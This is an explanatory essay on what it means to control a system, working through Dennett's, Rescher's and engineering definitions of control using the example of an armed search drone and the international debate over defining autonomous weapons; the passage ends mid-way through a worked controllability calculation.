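# What it means to control a system, and what becomes of control when the system chooses its own states

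## Systems, states and controllers

To control something is, roughly, to be able to determine its state. A driver controls a car, a handler controls a dog, and a person may control their temper. Philosophers came to the idea largely through the problem of free will, and engineers through machines. Soldiers, lawyers and diplomats now argue over it too, because some weapons can find their own targets. The rough definition works for a valve but causes problems when a thing determines some of its own states, and more exact definitions differ on such cases.

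Suppose a pilot at a ground station flies an armed drone by joystick for the first half hour after takeoff. When she pushes the stick left, the drone banks left, and a camera in the nose shows her the result. Then she enters a heading and an altitude and lets go of the stick. An autopilot holds the course and brings the drone back when a gust pushes it off, often before she could have noticed. Later she marks out a search area, picks a type of target from a menu, such as a working air-defence radar, and presses a key. The drone circles, compares the signals it receives with stored examples, and dives on the first good match without anyone approving the strike.

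A pilot clearly controls a drone while her hand is on the stick. When the drone is on autopilot, most people would still say she controls it, although a circuit does the steering for minutes at a time. Opinions split once the drone is over the search area. She sent it there and chose what it would look for, but she could not have said which radar it would hit, or whether it would hit one at all. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), this uncertainty sets such weapons apart from a remotely operated drone, which may leave every decision about targets to a human.

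### The parts of a control relation

The drone is the *system*, the thing being controlled or not. A system can also be a valve, a dog, a weapon or a person. Where to draw its boundary is partly a matter of choice, and the choice affects what counts as controlling it. If the autopilot is part of the drone, the drone steers itself when on autopilot. If the system is only the airframe and engine, a separate autopilot steers it. Some disputes about who controls a machine are therefore about which parts belong to the machine.

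A *state* is a condition that the system can be in, such as "climbing", "searching", "attacking target 2" or "switched off". The same condition can be described as a coarse state, such as "attacking a radar in this area", or a fine one, such as "attacking this radar now". A person may be able to bring about the coarse state without controlling the fine one. Computer scientists also speak of internal states, which Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard explain in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They describe an internal state as the configuration of an artificial agent while it performs some operation, for instance the values in a neural network at a given moment, and say that a change from one internal state to the next corresponds to a change in behaviour. The pilot cares about the drone's outward states, but over the search area the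 drone's internal states determine which outward state comes next.

No controller can put a system into every conceivable state. The *normal range* is the set of states that the system can enter during ordinary operation. A fixed-wing drone can turn, climb to its ceiling and dive. It cannot hover, but that does not mean the pilot has lost control of it. The drone can also end up wrecked, but that state is outside its normal range.

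A system can vary within its range in several independent ways at once, and each of these is a *degree of freedom*. A rigid aircraft in free flight has six, three for position and three for orientation, and the camera, the radio and the weapon add more. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 360 whole-degree headings and ten altitudes there are already 3,600, without counting speed. A pilot who had to hold each of these settings by hand would have little attention left for anything else. Several parties can also share control of one machine by controlling different degrees of freedom. On autopilot, the machinery holds heading and altitude while the pilot controls the camera and the trigger. When she presses the key over the search area, the machinery takes control of the trigger as well.

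A *controller* is whoever or whatever has wants, or something like wants, about the system's state and can act on them. The pilot is a controller, but the wind is not, because it pushes the drone about without trying to bring about any particular heading. The autopilot is a less clear case. It has a set heading, detects departures from it and acts to remove them, and the phrase "something like wants" is meant to cover this sort of behaviour. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, accepts talk of control at this level, using the example of the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

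A controller also does not need to control everything that acts on the system. Wheeler takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and illustrates it with a footballer who cannot alter the wind but can allow for it, or even use it, when bending a free kick into the goal. Similarly, the pilot cannot control the gusts, but she needs only enough power over the drone to offset them. Someone who can make a state more or less likely, but cannot determine whether it occurs, is better described as having *influence*. A ground crew that paints a decoy to look like a radar influences where the drone will dive, but may not control it.

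The *operator* is the human controller who uses the machine. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons defines the term in much the same way, as a person who operates a platform or weapon system (quoted in Sari (2026), *Target Selection by AWS*). In the drone example, the operator is the pilot, who pressed the key. The operator is distinct from the other people who shape what the drone does, such as the engineer who decided how close a match has to be before the drone dives and the commander who decided to conduct a search and where.

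*Feedback* is information about the system's state that returns to the controller in time to alter what the controller does. Live video is feedback if the pilot sees it while she can still turn the drone, but only a record if she watches it the next morning. During joystick flight, the information goes to the pilot, who responds through the joystick. On autopilot, most of it goes to the autopilot instead. Over the search area, the designers may have given her a picture and an abort key, a picture alone, or neither. Being in charge is very different in each case, even though the drone finds radars the same way in all of them.

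A system that selects some of its own states by its own internal processes is a *self-controlling system*. Here "selects" means that a process inside the system determines which of its possible states occurs, whether or not the system has a mind. Taddeo and Blanchard require about the same of an autonomous system. A landmine doesn't qualify, because it only reacts to a trigger. An artificial agent qualifies if it can change its internal states without the direct intervention of another agent, even if it does so by following fixed rules. Some agents can also change their *transition rules*, the rules by which they pass from one state to the next, which makes them harder to predict. One version of the drone might dive whenever a match scores above a fixed number, while another might revise what counts as a match as it flies. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the UN Institute for Disarmament Research's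 point that a system that keeps learning in the field is no longer the system that somebody checked before deployment.

Wheeler prefers to place autonomy on a scale rather than set a minimum for it. Following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, he asks how far a thing's behaviour depends on its own past experience, how far the mechanisms behind that behaviour arose within the thing itself, and how far it can inspect and change them. The drone with fixed rules scores low on all three and a human being scores high. The two approaches are compatible, since one can set a minimum for autonomy and still rank whatever passes it. But both give us reason not to treat everything that "selects for itself" as alike, since a dog, a drone and a person are all self-controlling systems in the sense above but have little else in common.

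### Power, use and answerability

The word "control" is also ambiguous, whatever the system. It can mean having the power to determine a system's state, using that power, or being answerable for the result.

Having the power to control a system, using that power and being answerable for the result do not always go together. A pilot who reads her messages while her drone flies on autopilot could turn it at any moment, but she is not using that power. A child who gets hold of the joystick has the power and uses it, but few people would hold the child fully answerable for what follows. A commander may have to answer for a drone whose radio link failed an hour ago, even though the commander has been unable to control it since.

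Writers on weapons often want human control to do several of these jobs at once. Amoroso and Tamburrini, whom Taddeo and Blanchard quote, list three. Human control should act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not end in an attack on civilians. It should also secure the legal conditions for holding somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent, which in their view a machine is not, makes the decisions that affect people's lives. A fail-safe needs someone who is alert and has the power to intervene. But a rule can in principle make an officer legally responsible whatever that officer could have done, so a weapon might meet the legal requirement without having a working fail-safe.

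The opposite failure is a *responsibility gap*, a harm done by a machine for which someone ought to answer although nobody can fairly take the blame. Wheeler raises this worry about a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The company that owned the car, the designers, the engineers and the safety driver might each be responsible, and he doubts that any general rule will settle which of them is. Many people care about control chiefly because they want to close such gaps. But whether someone had the power to steer a machine is a separate question from whether that person should answer for what it did. The answer to the first is usually part of the evidence for the second. The accounts of control in the following sections are mainly about the power to steer.

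### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Over its search area, the drone is an *autonomous weapon* by the usual definition: a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition dates from the first version of the US directive, in 2012. Gubrud (2015), a critic of the policy behind it, praises the wording for avoiding arguments about free will. A weapon is autonomous in this sense if it can act without anyone intervening again, even if a person is watching and could override it.

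Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selecting a target is a process with many stages, and that people carry out some of them even for the most autonomous weapon. They decide which category of object is a lawful target, build the profile that the sensors will match against, and set how confident a match must be. They cannot pick out the individual target beforehand. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. In the vocabulary above, people settle the coarse state in advance and leave the fine state to the machine.

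The directive also has a category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. Gubrud objects that it never explains how an operator must specify the target, whether by name, location, type or behaviour. If type is enough, then the pilot who chose "radar" from a menu selected the target, and the hunting drone is only semi-autonomous. He concludes that the distinction will be impossible to maintain as the technology improves, and would call any system autonomous while it runs without further human intervention.

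Taddeo and Blanchard collected 12 official definitions of autonomous weapons, from states and from bodies such as NATO, and found that they stress different features. The US definition of 2012 expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. China's position paper of 2018 lists basic characteristics that include the absence of human intervention and control during the whole task and the impossibility of stopping the device once someone has started it. If the hunting drone had a working abort key, it would be an autonomous weapon under the US definition but not under the Chinese one. Two governments could therefore both promise to ban autonomous weapons but mean different machines.

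That disagreement has since narrowed. States party to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. For two years the group argued over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" its targets as well as select and engage them. The word was removed from the draft in May 2025 and restored that December. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report that includes a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, as its chair told a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to a United Nations transcript, he had said shortly before the adoption that the group understood the characterization to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also said that it applies even if humans chose the class of targets, so long as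 the system itself determines which members of the class to attack. On that reading, the characterization covers the hunting drone, though it is not yet binding. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that governments at the review conference in November agreed to continue talking for another two years.

Taddeo and Blanchard also object to some of the older definitions, particularly the French one, that treat autonomy as the absence of human control. They argue that a machine can be fully autonomous and still be under human control, because autonomy concerns whether another agent intervenes in what the machine does, and people can exercise control at other levels, such as by deciding whether to deploy it or choosing which tasks to give it. Whether they are right depends on what control is.

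### Five accounts of control

Dennett says in *Elbow Room* (1984) that a controller controls a system if it can drive the system into whichever of the system's normal states it wants. A stricter account requires that the controller be able to guarantee the result. A third requires only that the controller succeed dependably and be able to foresee well enough what will happen. On a fourth, control depends on whether the system's conduct responds to the relevant human reasons. This account has shaped the demand for "meaningful human control", which many people think every weapon must remain under, though the amount and kind of control this requires are disputed. On the last account, whoever sets the goal has control, even when someone or something else does all the work of reaching it.

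The five accounts of control give much the same result when the pilot flies the drone by joystick, at least while the link is sound and the pilot is good. They differ when she only assigns it a search area, where she can make the drone attack some radar, but not a particular one.

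## Dennett's definition of control as the power to steer

Dennett's definition comes from *Elbow Room*, a book about free will that grew out of lectures he gave at Oxford in 1983. People who worry that they lack free will often picture themselves as puppets, with the past or the laws of physics pulling the strings. *Vrije Wil* (Gransier, 2015), a Dutch undergraduate thesis on the book, quotes Dennett's complaint that philosophers have "conjured up a host of truly frightening bugbears" of this sort. A puppeteer controls a puppet, so one way to find out whether the past is a puppeteer is to ask what control requires.

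Dennett writes on page 52 that A controls B if and only if the relation between them lets A get B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a card written for British defence teams, splits this definition into an intention about what state a thing should be in and the ability to bring that state about.

### The definition clause by clause

A controller has to want something of the system. This distinguishes controllers from other causes, and what the controller wants determines what counts as success. If the pilot wants the drone to fly north and it does, she has steered it well, but the same flight would be a failure if she had wanted it to go south.

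The words "can drive" make control a power that a person may have without using. Most of the difficulty comes from "can", which is vague. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained about this in his draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988). He thought Dennett was closer to AI researchers than most philosophers were, but not concrete enough to help them much.

McCarthy preferred a definition that he and Patrick Hayes had published in 1969. It covers automata, simple machines that move between a finite number of states in response to signals. Automaton 1 can put automaton 3 in state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals on automaton 1's output lines would put it there, even if automaton 1 never sends that sequence. To find out what automaton 1 can do, one replaces its outputs with outside signals and works out how the rest of the system would respond.

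This sense of "can" is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. McCarthy imagines a robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder. To plan, it has to work out that it can do the jobs in either order, and then choose to paint the ceiling first because that keeps paint off its feet. If it reasoned instead that it was a deterministic device and would do whichever job it was fated to do first, it would never make a plan.

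"Whichever" rules out people who can produce only one result. Suppose a drone always flies home when its radio link fails, and someone on the ground has a jammer that can break the link. That person can send the drone home whenever they like, but cannot make it climb, turn east or search a different valley. Even if that is all they want, they are not controlling it in Dennett's sense.

The last clause limits the demand to the system's normal range, so it doesn't count against the pilot that her fixed-wing drone can't hover.

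### Why "might want" matters

Call the drone's normal range N, and let W be the set of states in N that A might want. Let r(a) be the state that B enters if A performs action a. Then A controls B if and only if:

∀s ∈ W, ∃a: r(a) = s

In words, for every normal state s that A might want, A has some action that puts B in s.

Dennett's wording has "wants" where this version has "might want", but "whichever" only makes sense if it covers more than what A actually wants. Suppose a spectator at the airfield fence wants the drone to fly west. It is already flying west on autopilot and will continue whatever he does. If only his actual want mattered, he would pass the test by standing still, since the drone ends up in the state he wants. He fails once the test includes other directions he might want, such as east, because he can't turn the drone round.

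*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes a similar test for a person's control over their own actions. If I intend to raise my arm and it goes up, my intention made the difference only if my arm would have stayed down without the intention and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. The spectator's wish does not make this kind of difference to the drone.

It is safer to read "might want" broadly, so that W includes any normal state that somebody in A's position could want, and not only the states A is disposed to want. Someone could train himself, as some Stoics recommended, to want only what is going to happen anyway. If W included only the states he was disposed to want, he would count as controlling the weather, because it would always be in a state he wanted.

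The word "might" also doesn't require that the pilot could have wanted something different in exactly the same circumstances. We are asking what the drone would do in a slightly different situation, where she wanted it to go east. Dennett treats freedom in a similar way. Gransier explains his view with the example of a person who refuses to torture someone and would refuse every time if we could rewind the clock. On this view, we want the flexibility to act differently when the situation differs in a way that matters, for instance if a million lives depended on it.

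The formula is still too broad. A burglar in front of a safe could open it by entering the right sequence of digits, and he could also leave it shut, so an action exists for each state. But he doesn't know the sequence, and few would say that he controls whether the safe is open. A stricter version requires that if A wanted B to be in s, A would perform an action that puts B in s. The owner meets this condition because he knows the sequence, while the burglar does not. McCarthy and Hayes's "can" is the weaker kind, since it requires only that the right sequence of signals exists. Dennett's wording doesn't settle which version he meant, but the stricter one fits his talk of driving a thing where one wants it.

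### Causing and controlling

Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A rifleman can choose where to aim until he squeezes the trigger. Once the bullet leaves the barrel, he cannot change its path, although he is still the cause of its flight. An operator who launches a radio-guided missile also causes its flight, but if the truck she is aiming at turns out to be a school bus, she can still steer the missile into a field. The bullet and the missile might follow the same path and hit the same spot, but only the missile would have changed course if the person who launched it had changed their mind during the flight.

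The definition therefore has to apply at a particular time. The rifleman controlled where the bullet would go until he fired. Much the same is true of a weapon that nobody can recall after launch.

Dennett's definition doesn't mention feedback, but in practice a controller can rarely do without it. According to Dennett (2019), all the control work of a ground-based drone pilot depends on feedback loops that give her current information about the effects of her joystick pushes and button presses. Suppose she wants to fly due north in a crosswind that might push the drone five degrees off course. She has to steer five degrees to the left if the wind is from the west, and five degrees to the right if it is from the east. If she can see which way the drone is drifting, she can choose the right correction. Otherwise she needs one setting that works for every wind, and usually there isn't one.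 In perfectly still air she could manage without feedback for a while, as a good marksman does.

Dennett's definition also implies that something without wants can't control anything. The past and the laws of physics, like the wind, have no wants, so even if they determine everything a person does, they don't control that person. Dennett thinks much of the fear of determinism goes away once we stop imagining them as a puppeteer.

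Some people doubt free will without relying on the puppeteer. In *Just Deserts*, a debate with Dennett (Dennett and Caruso, 2021), Gregg Caruso argues that who we are and what we do ultimately result from factors beyond our control, so nobody truly deserves praise or blame. He can agree that the past doesn't control us, because his argument only requires that we don't control the past. Wheeler's example of the footballer is a partial reply. The footballer bends a free kick into the goal without controlling the wind, so causes beyond our control can leave us with plenty of control over what we do. But Caruso's conclusion is about desert, and a definition of control can't show whether the footballer deserves praise.

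Wheeler also draws on Dennett for a looser sense of control, in which outside things do control us and we should sometimes want them to. In imminent danger, reacting at once is better than deliberating. If someone leaps out of the way of a falling branch, the branch controls the leap in this looser sense. By the definition on page 52 it doesn't, because a branch has no wants. The control comes instead from whatever in the person keeps them out of the way of falling objects.

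### A knob for each degree of freedom

In the same lecture, Dennett uses the example of a remote-controlled drone. Each degree of freedom needs its own knob, lever or button, and the operator can't control any that lacks one. In *Our Brains, Our Selves*, a Tufts Now interview, he calls a degree of freedom "an opportunity for control". A robot arm might have one degree of freedom or five, and something has to control each of them.

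Suppose the pilot's drone can take any of 360 headings and ten altitudes, and its camera can point in any of eight directions. That makes 28,800 combinations. Now suppose the builders forgot the camera knob, so that the camera swings about in the airflow. The pilot can still choose any of the 3,600 combinations of heading and altitude, but she can't choose which of the eight directions the camera points in.

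The definition is more useful when we apply it to one degree of freedom at a time than to the drone as a whole. This pilot controls the heading and the altitude but not the camera, because she has no way of making it point left if she wants it to. If we applied the definition to the whole drone, the camera alone would force us to say that she doesn't control it, even though she can land it on a narrow runway.

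The rule of one knob for each degree of freedom is stricter than necessary. A car on a flat car park has three degrees of freedom, two for position and one for direction. The driver can steer and move forwards or backwards, but she can't slide the car sideways. She can still get into the space beside her by steering as she moves back and forth, and Dennett's definition requires only that she can get the car there. Engineers don't count knobs either. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* treats a network as controllable through a few of its variables if they can be used to move it from any configuration to any other. The knob rule is more plausible when a controller must adjust several things at once and has no time for repeated manoeuvres, like a pilot landing in wind.

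A knob is also useless if it isn't connected to anything, or if the operator cannot see what it does. A complete set of controls is therefore poor evidence that the operator has control.

### Moving the controls on board

A degree of freedom can be controlled even if it has no knob on the ground. The builders could put the control on board by fitting the camera with a sensor and a motor that keep it level. Dennett's account of autonomy extends on-board control to everything the pilot does. He and the philosopher Keith Frankish set out to develop a thought experiment that begins with a remotely controlled drone and then, in his phrase, emancipates it "step by step".

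The autopilot and target-matching software on the pilot's drone are already some of these steps. Its builders might next let it choose where to search, when to return for fuel and which signals to attend to. If they could build in every control that the human pilot exercises, the drone would be the only agent controlling it. Dennett calls this kind of self-control autonomy, and he says that it depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism. A fully deterministic circuit could give a drone control of its own heading, while a random one would probably make it crash.

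Engineers have moved controls on board for practical reasons. Hutchings (1983) describes in *The Autonomous Viking* how this happened with the two Viking spacecraft that went to Mars in 1975. The designers had planned for 90 days of intense observations and an extended mission ending in 1978. The spacecraft were still working well in 1978, so the project continued until 1980. During those extra years, delays in controlling the orbiters from Earth increased, so the ground crew gradually made the orbiters autonomous over two years. This kept them working and prolonged the mission.

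Dennett says that your brain does for your body what the remote pilot does for the drone, but not by watching an inner screen. You keep control by looking at the world, listening to it and touching it, so moving the controls on board does not mean installing a miniature pilot. In the Tufts Now interview he adds that no "traffic cop" in the head gives orders to the rest. Processes in the brain pull in opposite directions, and whichever wins steers for a while. He calls the self a "virtual governor", meaning that no place in the brain houses a governor.

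This makes his definition harder to apply, because it relates a controller A to a system B, and it is no longer obvious what A is. Perhaps A is the whole person and B is one of their activities, such as eating sweets. The philosopher Jenann Ismael thinks Dennett gives up too much. She agrees that nature is full of systems that only appear to have a central controller. But she argues that a person also steers using an internal model of the world and their own place in it, and that this gives us something to call the self without bringing back the little pilot. A self of this kind fits Dennett's definition better than a shifting coalition does, because a want can stay stable in the model long enough for the person to act on it.

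Self-control comes in degrees, in part because some things have more to control than others. In an abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018* (2018), Dennett says that human beings have far more degrees of freedom than other living things. At any moment we have to settle what to think about as well as what to do, and he says we never fully solve the problem of controlling all these degrees of freedom.

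Other agents can also attack a system's on-board control. The writer Sam Harris said that a puppet is free as long as it loves its strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that loving your strings means protecting them from anyone who would turn you into their puppet, and that this requires some privacy of thought. Someone who knows exactly how you respond to things may be able to steer you by arranging your surroundings. Dennett thinks some people have inflated this sensible wish for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which nobody needs. A little practical randomness is sometimes enough, as in Wheeler's example of tennis players who deliberately give up control over who serves by spinning a racquet.

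A drone with every control on board might still pursue goals that somebody else set, such as a list of targets. Wheeler holds that an agent is fully autonomous only if it can form a plan for its own life and change that plan as it learns. Dennett thought machines could in principle be as autonomous as people, but he did not want anyone to build such machines, because "we are very dangerous".

### Whether a thermostat wants anything

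If controllers must have wants, it is unclear whether an autopilot or a thermostat can be a controller. A thermostat behaves like one. It turns the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer, and on a winter's day it can bring the room to any temperature on the dial. Yet hardly anyone believes that a thermostat wants the room to be at the set temperature.

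Dennett's general view of wants suggests how he would reply. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage about computers in which Dennett says that something is an "intentional system" if the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and intentions and acting rationally on them. He says this test is pragmatic and doesn't require us to ask whether it really has them. By this standard, we may say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees if saying so helps us predict what it will do. McCarthy listed "the battle over the thermostat" in his notes on Dennett's good ideas, beside the remark that describing a thing this way isn't just shorthand for describing its physics.

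In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asked, as an objection to Dennett, why we should not always prefer chemical explanations to explanations by beliefs and wants. Chemical explanations rest on wider and deeper principles, and they can in theory be more precise. With a single thermostat, there seems to be little reason not to prefer the physical explanation, since saying that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch is as simple as saying that the thermostat wants 20 degrees. Talk of wants becomes more useful when one want covers many mechanisms. Another thermostat may have an electronic sensor instead of a metal strip, but someone who knows only that both "want" 20 degrees can predict what either will do when a window is left open. For a dog or a person, the physical explanation would be too long for anyone to use.

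Control can also be described without the word "want", as *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) does for both legal and technical regulation. On this view, control requires only a reference, which is a point or region among the system's possible states, and a setting for whether to reach or avoid it. Control systems get their goals from design or from a selective process such as evolution, while agents can generate their own.

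A bowl returns a nudged marble to the bottom, but it has no reference, because nothing in it stands for the bottom in the way that a thermostat's dial stands for 20 degrees. Turning the dial alone makes the thermostat bring the room to a different temperature, whereas changing where the marble comes to rest requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. The condition that a controller "might want" something else excludes the bowl and the wind, as it excluded the spectator at the fence, but it admits the autopilot.

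Some writers think a want has to matter to the thing that has it. *Grounding cognition*, a study of control in living things, argues that an organism's control mechanisms embody norms about how to respond to what it detects, and that the organism makes and adjusts those mechanisms itself. A thermostat, by contrast, gets its norm from whoever set the dial. Dennett may have moved toward this view. According to *Desire homuncularism*, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need parts with simpler forms of caring and agency of their own. Thermostats and autopilots have no such parts.

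But that later view is about what it takes to have a mind, so Dennett could hold it and still count thermostats as controllers. His definition of control requires a system to have wants only in the sense that we can say what would count as success for it. Being a controller is therefore nothing special, and it is certainly not enough to make a machine answerable for anything.

### Who fixes the normal range

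Whether someone has control can depend on what "normal range" means. The drone's normal range has to be what a drone of its kind does when it is working properly. Suppose the rudder jams and the drone can only fly straight. If its normal range were whatever it could do at the moment, that range would include only flying straight, and the pilot, who can make it fly straight, would absurdly have complete control.

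Dennett has a way to define a system's normal range. He often recommends the "design stance", in which one predicts what a thing will do by assuming that it works as designed. For the drone, we can ask the engineers. An animal has no engineers, but Dennett says that evolution designs things too, so what is normal for a dog's leg depends on what legs evolved to do. In both cases the range depends on the system's function, not on the wishes of whoever is trying to control it.

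This deals with the jammed rudder but leaves open how finely to divide the states. The maker of the hunting drone might list its states as "off", "flying to the area", "searching" and "attacking a radar in the area". If there is a radar in the area and the abort key works, the pilot can bring about each of these, so by this list she has control. A critic might divide the last state into "attacking radar 1" and "attacking radar 2". The drone enters both in ordinary operation, but the pilot cannot choose between them, so by this list she lacks control, even though the drone and the definition are the same. Both lists describe the design correctly, so the design stance gives no reason to prefer either.

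Perhaps the best reply on Dennett's behalf is that nobody needs a single correct list of states. Anyone who asks whether the pilot controls the drone has some set of states in mind and should say which. A mechanic may only want to know whether the pilot can bring the drone home. Someone who lives next to radar 2 wants to know something more specific, and the maker's list is too coarse for that. *Can AI systems have free will?* makes a comparable point when it treats highly specific brain states as too fine-grained to be the variables that control human action. The right level of detail depends on what one is trying to explain or, with a weapon, on what people have reason to care about.

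Another problem with restricting control to normal states is that a fail-safe matters most when something has broken, and a broken drone may be in a state that no list of normal states includes. By Dennett's definition, a pilot could have full control of a working drone and still have no way to bring it down safely once its software has gone wrong.

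## Control as the power to guarantee a result

The formula for Dennett's definition treated the drone's state as the result of the pilot's action alone, but the state also depends on the wind, luck and what other people do. If the pilot can get her drone home only when the wind drops, she has an action that sometimes works, and it is not obvious that this is enough for control.

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already set a stricter standard in *Essays in philosophical analysis* (1969), under which people control something only if they can definitely make it happen or definitely prevent it. In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (2019), Jason Winning calls Rescher's essay important but underappreciated, quotes it at length, and uses it to develop his own account.

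### Assuring and preventing

Rescher defines positive control as "the power to assure a desired result" and negative control as "the power to prevent an undesired result". We can add both to the earlier notation. Let c stand for everything that A's action doesn't settle, such as the weather and other people's choices, and let r(a, c) be the state that B enters if A performs action a in circumstances c. Then A has positive control over the state s if

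∃a ∀c: r(a, c) = s

and negative control over s if

∃a ∀c: r(a, c) ≠ s

A has positive control over a state s of a system B if A has an action that puts B in s whatever the circumstances, and negative control if A has an action that keeps B out of s whatever the circumstances.

Rescher's example is a reservoir whose outlet pipe has two shut-off valves in a row. Person A works the first valve and person B the second.

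| A's valve | B's valve | Does water flow? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Yes |
| Open | Closed | No |
| Closed | Open | No |
| Closed | Closed | No |

A and B each operate one of two valves in series on a pipe. Each can stop the water by closing their own valve, whatever the other does, so each has full negative control over the flow. Neither can ensure a flow alone, because water flows only if both valves are open. Together they can ensure it, so Rescher says that each has partial positive control and that they jointly have full positive control.

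Armies use the same arrangement when two officers must turn separate keys to launch a missile, so either officer can prevent the launch but neither can carry it out alone. If we instead give the reservoir two pipes side by side, with one valve on each, either person can ensure that some water leaves, and neither can stop it alone. The valves are the same as before, so we can't tell what kind of control someone has by looking only at the device they operate.

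Whether control is positive or negative can also depend on how we describe the result. We can say that A can prevent a flow or that A can assure a dry pipe. When only two results are possible, the power to prevent one is the power to assure the other. With three or more, the power to prevent one result may not be enough to assure any particular other. For example, a signalman who can keep a train off platform 1 may be unable to choose between platforms 2 and 3.

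### Influence and the rigged wheel

Someone who takes vitamin pills may be less likely to catch a cold. Rescher calls this influence and distinguishes it from partial control. The two people at the valves have partial control because they can guarantee a flow by cooperating, whereas taking the pills only changes the probability of a cold.

He illustrates the difference with a rigged roulette wheel. The gambling house controls the outcome if it can select the winning number, but has only influence if it can just change the probabilities. An honest wheel with 37 pockets lands on 17 about 2.7% of the time. A weak magnet that raises this to 20% gives the house influence, even though an accomplice who kept betting on 17 would soon be rich. A magnet strong enough to draw the ball into 17 every time gives the house positive control over 17. A device that keeps the ball out of 17 and leaves the rest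 to chance gives it negative control over 17, but only influence over the other numbers.

A house with a strong magnet fixed under 17 would still fail Dennett's test, because it can't produce whichever number it might want. It is in the same position as the person with the jammer, who could only send the drone home. Rescher's definitions apply to one result at a time, whereas Dennett's covers the system's whole normal range. Someone who met both standards would satisfy

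∀s ∈ W, ∃a ∀c: r(a, c) = s

If control is the power to guarantee a result, then a controller must have, for every state it might want the system to be in, an action that produces that state in all circumstances. Hardly anyone has this much control over anything if "all circumstances" includes earthquakes and broken cables. A claim to guarantee a result therefore needs a list of the circumstances it covers. People who find even that too strict can require only dependable success, which comes in degrees.

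Feedback makes the standard easier to meet. The pilot in the crosswind had no single setting that would guarantee her course, but if she can see the drift, she can adopt the rule of steering against it, which works in every wind. She then meets the standard, provided we count such rules among her actions. Seeing the other valve would not help person A in the same way, because A cannot make the water flow when B's valve is closed.

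Rescher also holds that nobody controls a thing in every respect. A driver in "full control" of a car still can't make it go sideways or upwards. We control only certain aspects, such as speed or direction, and engineers call each of these a control parameter. This is close to Dennett's advice to look at one degree of freedom at a time. But Rescher counts the car's inability to go upwards as a limit on the driver's control, while Dennett counts it as part of the car's normal range.

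### A veto over each attack

Suppose the builders change the hunting drone so that it reports each radar it is about to attack, then waits ten seconds before diving. If the pilot presses a key in that time, the drone leaves that radar alone and keeps searching. There are three radars in the area, and the pilot wants the drone to destroy radar 2. It reports radar 1 and then radar 3, and she refuses both. It may now find radar 2, or it may run low on fuel and fly home.

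With only a veto, she has negative control over each attack but no positive control over which radar the drone attacks. She can guarantee that it won't attack a particular radar, and by refusing every time she can guarantee that it attacks nothing, but she can't make it attack radar 2.

If the drone were certain to propose every radar in the area before it ran out of fuel, however, the operator could refuse each one until it proposed radar 2, and her vetoes would amount to a choice. So whether a veto lets an operator guarantee a result depends on what the machine does after a refusal.

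In the opposite arrangement, an operator might pick radar 2 from a list and launch a weapon that flies there and cannot be recalled. As long as the weapon is reliable, he has positive control over which radar it attacks. But if an ambulance parks beside the radar while the weapon is in the air, he cannot stop the attack. An official who promises that a human will control every attack could have either weapon in mind.

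Whether negative or positive control matters more depends on what the control is for. One of the roles Amoroso and Tamburrini give to human control is that of a fail-safe, which needs only negative control because it only has to stop attacks. A commander who has to silence a particular radar before aircraft fly past it needs positive control.

### Controllability in engineering

Engineers use a definition that goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. A system is *controllable* if, from any state, some finite sequence of inputs would take it to any other state. This is much like Dennett's definition, but it leaves out what the controller wants. It is also close to McCarthy and Hayes's "can", since it requires only that the right inputs exist.

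The state of a trolley on a straight, frictionless track consists of its position p and its velocity v. At each step, p becomes p + v and v becomes v + u, where u is the operator's push. The trolley starts at rest at position 0, and the operator wants it at position 3 with velocity 1. A push of 3 followed by a push of −2 achieves this.

| Step | Input u | Position p | Velocity v |
|---|---|---|---|
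| Start | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The first push doesn't move the trolley during the first step, because the new position depends on the old velocity. It sets the velocity to 3, so the trolley moves to position 3 during the second step, while the second push reduces the velocity to 1. Any two inputs u₁ and u₂ from the same start give position u₁ and velocity u₁ + u₂. The operator can therefore reach any position p and velocity v by choosing u₁ = p and u₂ = v − p. She controls both quantities with one lever, which is another reason to doubt that each needs its own input.

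For larger systems, engineers use the *rank test*. They write the rule for the next state as

next x = Ax + Bu

where x is the list of state variables, the matrix A describes how the system changes by itself, and B describes what the input does. Here x is (p, v), A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is (0, 1), because a push of one unit adds 1 to the velocity and nothing to the position. One step later, the same push has also added 1 to the position, so its effect is AB = (1, 1). The final state in the example is the sum of the two pushes' effects:

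3 × (1, 1) − 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

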